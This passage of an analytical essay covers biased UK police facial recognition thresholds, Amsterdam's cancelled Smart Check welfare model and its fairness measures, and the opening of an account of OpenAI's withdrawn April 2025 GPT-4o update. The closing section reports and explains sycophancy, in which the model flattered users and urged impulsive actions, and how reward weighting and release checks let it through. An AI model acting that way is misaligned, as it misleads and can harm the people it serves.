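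The real database is also about 105 times as large as the test database, and each extra face is another chance of a false match. In a later test of a different product, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory assumed that false positives rise in proportion to the number of reference images, as long as the rate stays small. By that rule, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. The threshold of 0.9 produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, which would become about 8% in the full database.

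The extra images would affect some groups more than others. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, and the test database held about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnicity. If the national database has the same mix of sex and ethnicity as recent arrests, it has about six times as many images of Black women as the test did, but more than 400 times as many of White men. False positives could therefore increase much more in searches for White men than in searches for Black women. The real gap between groups may be narrower than the measured one, but only because searches for the other groups would produce more errors.

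The laboratory tested the software without officers' checks. Officers should catch some of the errors, but these can be hard to spot. The software picks the closest lookalikes from millions of faces, so a false candidate will usually resemble the person far more than a random stranger would.

### A month at the higher threshold

Officials had some evidence of the bias before 2024. After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found that the software returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also produced more false positives for women and performed differently across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian based partly on internal police documents.

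Police chiefs learned of the NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered that the threshold be raised to a level at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and police leaders reversed the decision the following month. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month means from 14,000 to 3,500.

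According to council documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The fall from 56% to 14% can't establish that impact, because the figures cover possible matches, whether or not they identified the right person.

If the higher threshold was 0.9 and the laboratory's rates applied to real searches, the right person would have been in the database in about 15% of searches (0.14 ÷ 0.919). Lowering the threshold would have recovered a correct match in only about 1% of searches. Another 41% would have returned only the wrong people, so almost all of the lost leads would have been worthless.

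The police complaint may still have been justified. On blurred images, the higher threshold could have removed many correct matches, and the laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of their images. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to sample the searches that returned candidates only at the lower threshold and count how many of those candidates were the person in the picture. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

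The test identified the bias, and police leaders applied a control that worked, but the software's users were able to have it removed. American bank regulators would say that the challenge was competent but lacked influence. The users had little reason to want a strict threshold. Checking an extra candidate takes an officer a few minutes and might solve a crime, while the harm from a mistake falls mainly on a stranger in the database.

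Police were also under official pressure to run more searches. In April 2025, six months after the reversal, the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

### What regulators heard, and the official reply

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had found out only the previous week. She called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. William Webster, the Biometrics and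 Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight depends on the timely publication of such research.

The Home Office replied that the algorithm makes no decisions. Officers treat its results as intelligence, and both a trained user and an investigator must review every potential match and seek other evidence. The *Summary* adds that these safeguards existed before the test and that police had reissued the training and guidance. In effect, police accepted a known weakness in the software because they trusted human review to compensate for it, much as OSFI lets banks do.

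The Home Office also said the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" at the setting police use. It refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was, but according to the *Summary*, the software at that setting returned the true match in over 99% of searches where there was one. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. If police use such a threshold, the limited circumstances include at least a tenth of searches for Black women who are not in the database. At 0.75, they would include more than a third.

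As of November 2025, police documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests resulting from PND face searches. This is only mildly reassuring, because an officer may question an innocent person and move on without anyone recording an error. Nobody knows how often this has happened. The best-known British complaint involves live cameras rather than PND searches. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after a false match. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

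### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same volunteers and nearly the same reference images. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest for a false one was 3,051. With any threshold between the two, the software found every true match and returned no wrong people, so there was no difference between groups.

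This is a real improvement, and it leaves some margin for a larger database. The false positive rate fell from 10% to 1% as the threshold rose from 1,860 to 2,343, a roughly tenfold drop for every 480 points. If the rate kept falling at that pace, it would be about 0.004% at a threshold of 3,500, and about 0.4% at that threshold with 19 million reference images. This rough extrapolation suggests that much of the old system's bias had a technical solution.

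The gaps reappear outside the ideal range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although with so few volunteers the difference was not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference. The Home Office therefore claims only that police *can* use the new algorithm at settings with no significant variation.

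In the test, lowering the threshold below 3,052 would not have found any more true matches, because the software had already found them all. But if true matches on blurred stills score below 3,052, officers will again have a reason to ask for a lower threshold. Police would need to test the new software on images from real investigations to know how strong that pressure will be.

The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to go into use that year. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that it is in use.

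### Live cameras

Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. A false alert harms the passer-by, because an officer may stop them. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update, and evaluations of software from the company Corsight followed.

For its March 2026 test of that software, the National Physical Laboratory used video of the same volunteers walking through crowds during real police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the laboratory expected a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by. At that rate, the software would have wrongly flagged six or seven of the roughly 38,000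 people who passed the cameras on the busiest day of filming.

The laboratory considered the software equitable at this threshold, meaning that any differences between groups were either statistically insignificant or too small to matter in practice. But there were only seven false alerts, involving three volunteers, none of them White. That is too few to show a significant difference or to rule out an important one. A smaller test would have been easier to pass because it would have produced even fewer alerts.

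At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant and Black women had the highest false alert rate. The laboratory's verdict depended on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 faces, it expected one false alert for every 375 Black women who walked past, which is above the limit of one in 1,000 suggested in police guidance. With 1,800 faces, the rate would be about one in 3,700, so the laboratory called the same software at the same threshold equitable. Black women would still receive far more false alerts than White women, but few enough that the laboratory considered the difference unimportant. A force could therefore lose that result by adding names to its watchlist.

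### Inspections in 2026

When the Home Office published the Cognitec results, it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate's findings, which came out in November 2026, are the best available evidence on whether the manual safeguards work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of them.

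Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a face-search result was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted on a possible match without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate investigative action. Users also uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces. Inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

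These findings don't show how often the checks fail, and the cases of outright over-reliance were few. But the Home Office had told Wilding and Boffey that officers would carefully review the results before taking further action, and the inspectors found that this was not always true. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of the software, so people could become suspects without learning why. Missing logs also make it harder to find wrongful arrests or count correct matches.

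Forces also kept custody images that they should have deleted. This is partly a privacy problem, but it also affects accuracy, because each of these images is another possible false match that could put the person pictured on a list of suspects.

According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. Police recorded a share of 56% before they raised the threshold in 2024, but the two figures may not count the same searches. A rise in possible matches could mean better images, a more complete database or more mistakes.

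CaraComp also reports American research on the best-performing face recognition system as of March 2025. False positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. So buying a more accurate algorithm doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and police will have to keep testing each new version by group.

In August 2026 the ICO reported on its own audits of five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Compliance was better for live cameras than for searches of stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Forces seem to have taken more care with live cameras, which are more visible, even though they run hundreds of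 thousands of searches of stored images each year.

The inspectors also said that legislation had not kept up with the technology and that no comprehensive statute governed it, which made it hard for forces to know what safeguards they needed. A week earlier, the government had promised new laws and an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In 2024, the existing regulator could not object to the lower threshold because nobody had told it about the bias. A new watchdog would have the same problem unless police had to send it their test results and tell it whenever they changed the threshold.

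## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city found bias in the model and corrected it, then found a different bias when the model went live in 2023. It cancelled the project, whereas British police leaders went back to a threshold that they knew gave biased results. Smart Check is useful evidence of what careful model governance can do about bias, because the city followed nearly all the standard advice and then let journalists examine the results.

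The city had good reason to be careful after an earlier Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, recounted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

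### Building Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

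The city chose an explainable boosting machine, one of the readable additive models that Rudin recommends over black boxes. The model learns a separate curve for each feature, which shows how much each value raises or lowers the score. Training cycles through the features repeatedly, adjusting each curve slightly to reduce the remaining errors. To score an applicant, the model looks up the applicant's value on every curve, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Some versions also learn joint effects for pairs of features.

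Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Suppose the model starts every applicant at −0.1, and one applicant gets +0.3 for an earlier period on benefits, −0.2 for assets and +0.4 for the number of addresses on file. If the other features add nothing, the sum is 0.4. The usual conversion, 1/(1 + *e*^(−sum)), gives a score of 0.60, so the application goes to an investigator. If the number of addresses had added only 0.2, the score would have been 0.55 and the application would not have been flagged. Each feature's contribution is visible in the sum, so the city did not need a post-hoc explanation.

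The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are features that correlate with a protected characteristic. A postal code, for example, can reveal a good deal about ethnicity. But almost any fact about a person's circumstances can be a partial proxy. If recent migrants tend to have lived at more temporary addresses, a model that counts addresses will treat them differently even if nationality isn't one of its features. The city still needed applicants' nationality and gender to test for such differences.

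The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that deciding whether a case had been "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half carried that label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The model was learning to tell strong suspicions from weak ones, but then had to screen applications that were mostly unremarkable.

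### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, after its feedback, reduced the number of variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

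The first objection was to profiling applicants at all, and testing the model for bias couldn't resolve it. The second was the base-rate problem, which also made most of the bank's fraud alerts and the hospital's sepsis alerts false. The 3% figure doesn't prove the second objection, because the city was also looking for honest mistakes that would leave people in debt. But the council had identified a weakness that later mattered in the pilot.

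The city carried on with Smart Check despite the council's request to stop. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on a municipal research site, lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the council with "valuable input", but doesn't mention that request.

### The first model and four measures of fairness

The city tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, were poor. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

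The team also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

Lighthouse Reports published enough of the first model's results to reconstruct what the model did with 1,000 applicants from each group. The numbers below are rounded.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
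| Rightly flagged | 353 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 244 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

The journalists' methodology defines four ways to turn such counts into a measure of fairness. Under each, a model is fair if the figure is the same for both groups.

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
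| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Of those not worth investigating, what share does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share is not worth investigating? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, for example, is 177 / (177 + 226), or about 44%. The false discovery rate is one minus the positive predictive value. The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

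The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. This choice was reasonable but not neutral. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of its applicants who are not worth investigating. In these data that proportion was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. Even if the city had equalised the shares perfectly, among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch ones would have been about 1.3 times (0.53 / 0.40) as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones. This gap nearly disappears when few applications deserve investigation. If 7% of non-Dutch and 5% of Dutch applications did, the ratio would be only 1.02.

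None of these measures is a legal test of discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that Amsterdam wrote its own *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. It adds that lawyers and data scientists often remain unsure how far such measures overlap with the law.

The table also suggests where the first model's bias may have come from. The base rates are about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, so the figures probably describe past investigations rather than ordinary applications. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, so the model does not seem to have simply copied their prejudice. They may have needed less evidence to send a Dutch applicant to an investigator. If so, a larger share of the Dutch investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would have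 learned to treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of trouble, even if both groups made mistakes equally often. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

### Reweighting the past

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Training normally reduces the total error over all past cases, counting each case equally. The city instead gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and non-Western applicants who had not been, and less weight to everyone else.

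A common way to set the weight for each combination of nationality and outcome is to divide the number of cases expected if the two were unrelated by the actual number. The next table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented cases, of which 510 were worth investigating.

| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |
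| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 45% of the Western ones were worth investigating. After weighting, both figures were 51%, so the model could no longer reduce its errors by learning which features correlate with nationality.

Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so reweighting could only work through proxies, by changing how the model used addresses, assets and the other features. Those changes affect everyone who shares the features. They also depend on how closely the features tracked nationality in the old data, and that relationship may be different for later applicants.

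In testing, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents had been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

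Before the pilot, the city submitted an entry called *Researchworthiness* to the official Dutch Algorithm Register. The entry describes Smart Check as fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications. It still contains both claims, although the register now lists the model as out of use.

### What the impossibility result proves

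The gap in false positives shrank, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" and compares it to whack-a-mole, saying that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The theorem behind this claim proves something weaker.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this result during a debate about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because when two groups have different recorded reoffending rates, a rating can be equally reliable for both and still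 wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in one.

Write *b* for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and TPR for the true positive rate, which is the share of cases worth investigating that the model flags. In a group of *N* people:

1. There are *bN* people worth investigating, and the model rightly flags TPR × *bN* of them.
2. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × *bN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
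3. There are (1 − *b*)*N* people not worth investigating. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate.

The result is

FPR = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For Smart Check's first model, the three factors are as follows.

| | *b* | *b* / (1 − *b*) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 59.7% | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.592 | 0.439 |
| Dutch | 47.0% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.444 | 0.259 |

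The formula reproduces the published rates, as it must for any table of this kind, and separates the causes of the gap. The difference in base rates alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate about 1.67 times the Dutch one. The model's higher true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants widened the gap, but its flags were also more often correct for them, which narrowed it.

If two groups have different base rates but a model has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both, the second and third factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a model that never flags a true case, which is trivial, and a model whose flags are never wrong, which is unattainable. Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended, so a tool whose ratings were equally reliable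 for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

The theorem therefore rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but it doesn't show that every improvement on one measure makes another worse. A hypothetical model applied to the same applicants illustrates this. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it rightly flags 500 and wrongly flags 50. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it rightly flags 390 and wrongly flags 50.

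| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 18.5 points | 11.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 3.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.3 points |

Every gap is smaller in the invented model because it makes far fewer mistakes. The journalists' description fits Smart Check better when its accuracy stays the same. Smart Check's flags were already more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, so a stricter standard for flagging them would usually widen that difference in reliability while narrowing the gap in false positives. It would also bring the shares of each group flagged closer together, so two measures of fairness would still improve.

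*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theorem matters less in practice because few organisations need exact equality. It finds that many combinations of error rates satisfy several fairness measures together if differences of up to five percentage points are acceptable and the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points. The base rates in Amsterdam's data differed by 13 points.

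This is encouraging, but even when such a combination is arithmetically possible, developers may be unable to achieve it. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search real datasets for suitable groups of people, but nobody has those outcomes when an application arrives. Even with them, the researchers sometimes found no suitable group. In one Ukrainian school examination, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, no selection met all the conditions.

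They also prove that combining characteristics, such as sex and race, never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had raised a related problem in a letter to officials. He warned that reweighting by nationality might help migrants overall but leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes, worse off, and that the city would have trouble detecting this.

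### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The Pulitzer Center story says officials planned to begin in March 2023, the register gives April to July, and the methodology published by Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register entry describes the pilot as under way and its evaluation as still to come, so its dates were probably planned ones. June to August is the best estimate of when the model screened all incoming applications, and it also fits the register's end date of September 2023.

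The accounts also differ on the caseworkers' role. The Pulitzer Center says the model was launched on a limited set of applications that a person also reviewed, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. Both could be true if a short side-by-side phase came first. If caseworkers did not screen the same applications, the city could not directly compare their decisions with the model's.

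The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations than before, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be flagged wrongly, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, and a rough calculation shows how far off it could have been. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of being one of them, or odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, those odds are multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives about 0.096. A score of 0.56 would then mean a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

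Nobody knows the true share of applications that deserved investigation, and the pilot's flags were more reliable than this calculation implies, but the direction of the error is clear. The city could have fixed it by correcting the scores for the lower base rate, or by using the trial on ordinary applications to set the threshold, though neither step would necessarily have removed the new bias.

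### Why the bias reversed

The simplest explanation is chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The standard error of that gap is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap at least as large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated both groups alike. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, a gap that large would arise only about one time in thirty. The city also compared several groups, which made at least one misleading gap more likely. Chance could therefore explain some of the reversal, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gap by nationality, which Lighthouse Reports calls substantial.

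Distribution shift is also plausible, but the large difference between the training cases and ordinary applications isn't enough to explain the results. The reweighted model had looked fair on nationality in the earlier test, which used ordinary applications from 2021 and 2022. Something must have changed by the summer of 2023, such as who was applying or how closely features like addresses tracked nationality. Reweighting could then have overcorrected. Overcorrection can't directly account for the reversal between men and women, because the city had never reweighted by gender. Retraining may have changed how the model treated women as a side effect, a danger that D'Amour and colleagues found in models with equal test scores.

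*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), a paper on changing base rates, warns practitioners not to use such changes to dismiss fairness concerns that have other causes. In Amsterdam, the labels are an obvious possible cause. Staff decided whether each flag had been justified, so any change in their judgement would look like a change in the model. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had before it. Staff may have been more willing to clear people in these groups once an investigation began, in which case some of the measured bias, in both the old process and the pilot, came from how staff labelled the cases.

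The available evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. To test the labels, the city could have had two investigators independently judge the same applications, with names, gender and nationality removed, and counted how often they disagreed. To test for chance, it needed more applications. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have provided roughly 6,400 applications, enough to halve the standard error. The city could have run the model silently during that time, as hospitals do with sepsis alarms, so that no applicant was investigated because of it.

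### The audit by remote control

Much of this evidence comes from an unusual arrangement between the city and journalists at Lighthouse Reports. In January 2023 Lighthouse requested the model's code, documents and data, and the city promptly handed over what it legally could. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. The totals covered eight demographic groups, at three stages of the project, before and after reweighting.

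The method could work for other public bodies that can't release personal data, but auditors have to trust that the totals are genuine because they can't check them. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering. However, it found that the city could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test sets, and that the new results for the reweighted model did not quite match the city's own bias report, though the conclusions were substantively the same. A bank validator would still want to know why a developer could not reproduce the test that approval had depended on.

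Audits like this are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, finds that researchers have written a great deal about such systems but have seldom independently evaluated any in use. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

### Who thought the cancellation was a success

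Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for Amsterdam, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' project page for the investigation, dates the decision to autumn 2024, nearly a year after its reporting began. The 2024 date is probably a mistake, because the records request dates from January 2023, and "nearly a year" after that fits November 2023.

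The cancellation can be read as governance working. De Koning had liked that the city was willing to find out whether the model worked, instead of insisting that it must. Officials had decided to judge it on bias and performance, it fell short on both, and they stopped it within months. Groot Wassink said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a model that showed "enormous bias". The official with the power to stop the model also expected to take the blame if it went wrong, whereas in the British case the people who wanted a fairer threshold lacked the influence to keep it.

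The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is a modest sum for finding out that a system doesn't work, compared with the cost of the childcare scandal. But de Koning thought the results called for more testing, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own test had found to be biased. Officials promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but have postponed it several times.

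The Participation Council had asked for the project to stop 20 months earlier. Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members, was not surprised by the result and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory as well. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal instead with the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in people's lives, and officials' distrust of recipients. Elected councillors also had little say. Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party said the city told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

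The people Smart Check would screen had a stronger complaint than the officials' account allows. They objected to building it at all, while the reviews that approved it dealt mostly with how to build it responsibly. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city who had helped explain the project's aims, later ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again. Amnesty International goes further, calling for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and for public bodies to stop using them before any ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026).

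A ban on profiling would remove the risk of a biased model, but the city would still have to decide whom to investigate. Random checks would spread the burden evenly but find fewer problems, and the city had measured bias in caseworkers' judgement. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could also be biased and overlook some groups more than others, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

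## A chatbot update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Amsterdam could judge Smart Check on evidence because officials had defined a wrongful flag beforehand and then counted how many occurred. OpenAI had no equivalent count when it updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. The update did well in most of the company's checks, and the first people who tried it liked it, but it flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

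The model was GPT-4o, a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text). OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The two post-mortems describe a failed release decision in unusual detail, but OpenAI is the only source for most of what they contain.

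Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, through replies that look better to the person judging them without being better. OpenAI found that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

### What changed in training

OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a huge body of text. It first trains this model further on examples of ideal replies, written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One signal may score correctness, another safety, and another how closely the reply follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The relative weights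 of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Staff usually tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

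The signal made sense, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

### How approval becomes flattery

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks ChatGPT for an opinion. One possible reply is candid about the risk, and the other praises the user's courage. The primary signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The approval signal, which predicts whether the user will press thumbs-up, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If *a* is the share of the total weight that goes to approval, then

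candid reply = 0.8(1 − *a*) + 0.5*a* = 0.8 − 0.3*a*

flattering reply = 0.5(1 − *a*) + 0.9*a* = 0.5 + 0.4*a*.

The two are equal when *a* = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Below that, training favours candour, and above it, flattery.

Suppose an update contains three changes, and each shifts 15 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to approval.

| Changes included | Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
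|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Any one | 15% | 0.755 | 0.560 |
| Any two | 30% | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| All three | 45% | 0.665 | 0.680 |

A team that tested each change alone would find that the candid reply still won comfortably. The problem appears only when the changes are combined, and even then the margin is small enough to look harmless. But reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many prompts, so even a slight preference can become a strong habit. Flattery is also easy to learn because praise suits almost any prompt, while a correct answer to one question doesn't help with the next.

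The approval signal also arrives too early. A user may approve a reply seconds after reading it, but the restaurant it encouraged them to open might fail a year later. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help, although someone who has come to depend on flattery may keep reporting satisfaction for a long time.

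Well before the update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, as did the models that developers train to imitate people's preferences. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but the release process included no test for it.

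### What the checks showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Free conversation with staff who know how the model should behave | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
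| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of live users | Users seemed to like it |

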